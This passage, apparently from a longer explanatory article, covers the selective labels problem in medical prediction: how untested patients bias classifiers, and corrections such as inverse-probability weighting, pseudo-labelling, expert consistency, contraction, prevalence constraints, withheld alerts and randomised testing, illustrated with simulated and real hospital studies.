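where mᵢ is 1 if the classifier is right about patient i and 0 if it is wrong. The same weights can be used in training.

Corbin and colleagues distinguish three ways patients can get labels. Selection is "completely at random" if it has nothing to do with the patient, "at random" if it depends only on recorded information, and "not at random" if it depends on the disease itself. They simulated all three with a perfectly calibrated model, whose AUROC was 0.84 in the whole population. Of the patients it flagged, 75% were sick.

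| Patients with labels | AUROC among labelled patients | Flagged patients who were sick, among labelled |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 63% |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 85% |
| Healthy patients twice as often as sick | 0.84 | 61% |
| Sick patients twice as often as healthy | 0.84 | 86% |

The AUROC didn't change in the last two rows because the labelled patients were still a random sample within each group, sick and healthy. But the model appeared to overestimate risk in one row and underestimate it in the other, even though its scores were correct.

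Weighting restored the true values in every row, but Corbin and colleagues knew each simulated patient's exact chance of being labeled, including how that chance depended on the disease. A hospital would need to know which untested patients were sick to estimate how often physicians test sick and healthy patients.

Weighting also works badly when physicians almost never test some kinds of patient. If they test one in 200 such patients, each tested patient counts as 200, and a single unusual result can dominate the estimate. Weighting can't correct for a kind of patient that physicians never test, because there are no results to weight.

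### Estimating disease and testing together

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a method for data in which physicians undertest one group and developers label untested patients as negative. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general technique that alternates between filling in missing values and refitting a model to the completed data. The procedure is:

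1. Train a disease model on tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, t, from the recorded information and the patient's group.
3. Give each untested patient the disease model's current score, Q, as a provisional label. Tested patients keep their results.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, using an additional penalty that depends on t.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores settle.

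For an untested patient, the additional penalty is −Q log(1 − pt), where p is the new score, Q is the provisional label, and t is the patient's chance of being tested. It lowers the score, and lowers it more if physicians usually test such patients. For example, if Q is 0.40, the total penalty is smallest at a score of 0.39 when t is 10%, and at 0.31 when t is 80%. This is meant to offset the untested-as-negative rule, which gives often-tested patients scores that are too high relative to everyone else's.

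In the main simulation, physicians tested a quarter of all patients. They were twice as likely to test members of one group, although the disease was half as common in that group. The new method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as negative and 0.815 for one trained only on tested patients. But when Chang and Wiens varied how patients' characteristics related to the disease, the tested-only model's AUROC fell as low as 0.623, while the new method's never fell below 0.768.

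The new method also had the most equal performance across the two groups, with a median area of 0.030 between their ROC curves, compared with 0.034 for the next best method. When physicians tested very few patients, every method left large differences between the groups. Training on only the tested patients was good enough when physicians tested most patients.

The researchers then used the records of 5,301 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, to predict sepsis over eight hours. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct. They hid some of the diagnoses using invented testing rules based on a triage score for sepsis. The method's median AUROC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had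 a smaller gap between Black and White patients than the method did, though one of these three ranked patients worse than chance.

The experiment used real patients but simulated the biased testing. Because no physician's private information influenced which labels were missing, the experiment can't show how well the method would correct for decisions that used such information.

### When physicians know more than the record

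The Begg–Greenes correction, inverse-probability weighting and Chang and Wiens's method all fail if physicians decide whom to test using information about illness that is missing from the data, such as how ill the patient looked. Researchers would need that information to correct for these decisions.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. When the decision-maker sees unrecorded information, the paper derives only a range of possible results. To get a single answer, it assumes that which cases get labeled depends only on recorded information and that every kind of case had some chance of being labeled.

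A hospital may be able to collect some of the missing information by having staff record why they did or did not order a test, only while it gathers training data. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, the weights that worked used the bedside sign, but the finished classifier did not take it as an input. The records would still miss anything staff noticed but could not put into words.

### Using cases on which physicians agree

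*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using physicians' agreement to fill in some of the missing labels. If almost no physician would test a certain type of patient, a developer can label those patients negative. Unlike the rule that labels every untested patient negative, this method leaves untested patients unlabelled if physicians disagree about testing them.

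Usually only one physician decides about each patient, so De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, train a model to predict the decision and look for cases it predicts with at least 95% confidence. They then estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Otherwise, if a single physician saw nearly all the patients of some type, for example, her habit would look like a consensus. The expert's decision becomes the label for cases that pass both checks. All other cases keep their recorded outcome, if there is one.

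The method can handle private information in the cases it labels, because the model couldn't predict decisions with 95% certainty if they depended heavily on something outside the record. The method doesn't address private information in the remaining cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the approach on real emergency patients' vital signs with 20 simulated triage experts. Hospitalisation was the recorded outcome, but the experts also knew that older patients and those in severe pain needed priority. A model trained on hospitalisation identified all patients who needed priority with an AUROC of about 0.80. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised the AUROC to 0.86, even when the experts were often wrong about other patients.

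Agreement among experts doesn't show that their decision is right. In another simulation, all the experts refused priority to every woman, and the AUROC fell to 0.60. When only half of them did so, the AUROC was 0.82, because their decisions about women were no longer consistent enough to be used as labels.

These simulations mainly concerned an outcome that left out some of what the experts cared about, rather than missing test results. So did the study's real-world example, which used 46,544 calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities later removed the child from home. Adding call workers' consistent decisions helped the model identify cases where families needed services, without making it noticeably worse at predicting removals.

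The 95% rule also works poorly for rare tests. At the hospital in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, physicians tested for a blocked artery in 2.9% of visits. A model could be 95% sure that most patients would go untested, including some whose heart attacks physicians had overlooked. Labelling all of these patients negative would be nearly the same as labelling every untested patient negative, so a developer would need a much stricter definition of agreement.

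### Using physicians who test more

Disagreement between physicians about whom to test can also help correct for missing results. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, which evaluates a classifier on the cases of the most lenient decision-maker. For testing, that is the physician who orders the most tests and so leaves the fewest results missing.

In the earlier example, three invented physicians each saw 1,000 patients, 100 of whom were sick. Lund tested 160 patients and found 70 of the sick, while Marsh tested 263 and found 83. To compare a classifier with Lund, a researcher ranks Marsh's 263 tested patients by the classifier's score and keeps the top 160. If 78 of those are sick, using the classifier to cut Marsh's orders would have found eight more sick patients than Lund did with the same number of tests.

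The researcher doesn't have to guess missing results, and the comparison is fair even if both physicians used private information. But patients must reach the physicians roughly at random. If Marsh worked in a clinic with sicker patients, the classifier would look better at finding disease just because disease was more common there.

The result also applies only to a classifier that removes some of Marsh's orders. She has already used her private information to exclude many healthy patients, so a classifier choosing from all 1,000 might do worse. Contraction also cannot show whether a classifier would find the 17 sick patients whom Marsh left untested. It is therefore better suited to studying overtesting than undertesting.

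Differences in skill cause another problem. Novak also tested 263 patients, but only 54 of them were sick. If she were the reference physician, even a perfect classifier could find at most 54 sick patients among those she tested, so it would look worse than Lund.

A single physician may also have too few test results to analyze alone. In the Medicare data on pulmonary embolism, physicians saw an average of 284 patients. One who scanned 8.2% of them, the rate among the highest-testing tenth of physicians, would have ordered about 23 scans and probably found fewer than two embolisms. Researchers would have to pool results from many high-testing physicians, who may differ in skill.

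### Adding what is known about the disease

If researchers know how common a disease is, they can work out the average risk among untested patients. Suppose physicians test 20% of a group, 30% of the tests are positive, and surveys show that 10% of such patients have the disease. Patients who tested positive make up 6% of the group, so the other 4% must be among the untested 80%, whose average risk is therefore 5%.

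This doesn't show which untested patients are at risk. Balachandar and colleagues combine the known prevalence with a model that includes private information, z:

r = xβ + z

P(Y = 1) = σ(r)

P(T = 1) = σ(αr + xδ)

Here r is a patient's risk score, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. α measures how strongly testing depends on risk, and δ captures other influences on testing, such as a screening policy based on age. The researchers can't observe z, so they assume a shape for its distribution and estimate how widely it varies.

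A closely related model, developed by the economist James Heckman in the 1970s, has the same weakness. Without further information, its estimates depend largely on the assumed shape of the equations. Balachandar and colleagues therefore add a constraint on the prevalence and a second constraint that some recorded characteristics affect testing only through risk, so their entries in δ are zero. Both constraints generally made the estimates more accurate in simulated data, though the researchers had generated those data from the model itself.

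The breast cancer study set the prevalence at 2%. Without that constraint, the model made the same mistake about age as the classifier trained only on tested women. With the constraint, the model also recovered some private information. Of the women with the highest estimates of z, 15.6% had a family history of breast cancer, which was not among the model's inputs, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest. According to the model, women at high genetic risk also had fewer mammograms than their overall risk would justify, which makes sense if their physicians didn't have the genetic results.

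The correction is sensitive to the prevalence figure. About 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer, so a prevalence of 2% implies a risk of about 1% among those who did not have one. A prevalence of 2.5% would imply a risk of about 2%.

Published disease rates often count only diagnosed cases, so they may depend on who was tested. If physicians undertest a group everywhere, its official rate will be too low, and a model that uses this rate will underestimate the group's need for testing. Perhaps half of pulmonary embolism cases are never diagnosed, so the official rate could be about half the true one.

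### Labels that disappear after deployment

A classifier can change who gets tested once a hospital starts using it. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford records to predict whether blood tests for troponin, sodium and haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) would be abnormal. In their proposed system, an alert would advise a physician against ordering a test if the model was nearly certain of the result.

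If physicians follow this advice, the hospital no longer gets the results that are easiest for the model to predict. The remaining results are harder to predict, so the model seems to get worse even though it hasn't changed. In simulations, its measured AUROC was up to 20% too low. A hospital could easily conclude that the model had failed and switch it off.

Results from physicians who ignore an alert and order the test anyway can't stand in for the missing results, because those physicians may have had a reason that isn't in the record, such as how the patient looked. Corbin and colleagues instead propose withholding a random 5% of alerts. If the model would raise an alert for 600 of 1,000 orders, the software withholds 30 of those alerts, the tests go ahead, and each result counts 20 times. The 400 orders without an alert count once each, and the evaluation leaves out results from physicians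 who overrode an alert.

In the simulations, this method recovered the true AUROC on average at every setting. Physicians' private information can't bias the estimate, because a random number generator selects which of the predictable results to keep. The main drawback is imprecision. If the software withholds only 1% of alerts, each result counts as 100 and the estimates become erratic.

Withholding an alert is also easy to justify, since the patient still gets the test a physician ordered. But every patient in this system already had an order, so the method measures how well the model predicts the results of ordered tests and provides no information about patients for whom nobody ordered one.

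If software recommends tests and physicians stop testing patients with low scores, no test result can show that a low score was wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which, after deployment, all the labeled cases are of one type and have the same outcome. Retraining on them can't correct the model's errors about other types of cases.

### Testing patients at random

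*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone can't reveal whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or from a real difference in disease. Finding out may require an experiment. The most direct experiment would be to test a random sample of the patients physicians would have left untested. Their results would show the risk in that group, regardless of any private information the physicians had used.

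To estimate a risk of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, a hospital would have to test about 1,500 patients. If the test were catheterisation, this would cost about $43 million at the prices in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study. It would also cause about seven strokes, nearly all in people without a blockage, so few ethics committees would approve it.

A laboratory could measure ferritin in blood left over from another order, at little cost and no physical risk. Researchers would have to keep patients' names to tell anyone who turns out to have a treatable disease, but then some patients would also receive false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 10%, testing 1,500 patients at a 1% risk of disease would produce about 149 false alarms and detect at most 15 true cases. An HIV test can have serious consequences for a person's private life, so patients should be able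 to refuse it even if the laboratory already has their blood.

Random testing is easiest to defend for patients close to the ordering threshold. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, testing and not testing are equally harmful at the threshold, so choosing between them at random does not make a patient there worse off. But patients whose disease nobody suspected would usually fall far below the threshold, so a study limited to borderline cases would miss most of them.

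A hospital can reduce the number of tests it needs by testing some groups of patients at higher rates than others. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, a guide to methods that combine a model's predictions with a small number of true labels, describes ways to collect labels where they are most informative. For example, a hospital might test 10% of patients for whom two risk models give conflicting predictions and 1% of the rest, then count each result from the first group as 10 patients and each result from the second as 100. Every patient must have some chance of being selected, and the hospital must know that chance.

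Expert judgment is cheaper but less reliable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about how patients would have recovered neurologically when decisions about their treatment made this impossible to observe. It treats the guesses as imperfect. Specialists could judge untested patients' charts in the same way, but they wouldn't know what the treating physician saw but didn't write down.

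Hospitals can also randomise who receives a classifier's advice instead of who gets a test. D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that such a trial can estimate the difference between decisions made with and without the system. Researchers can only set bounds on the performance of a system that no one used in the trial. If a trial showed heart attack scores to some physicians, researchers could therefore learn whether the scores improved their decisions, but not exactly how well the software would do if it ordered the tests itself.
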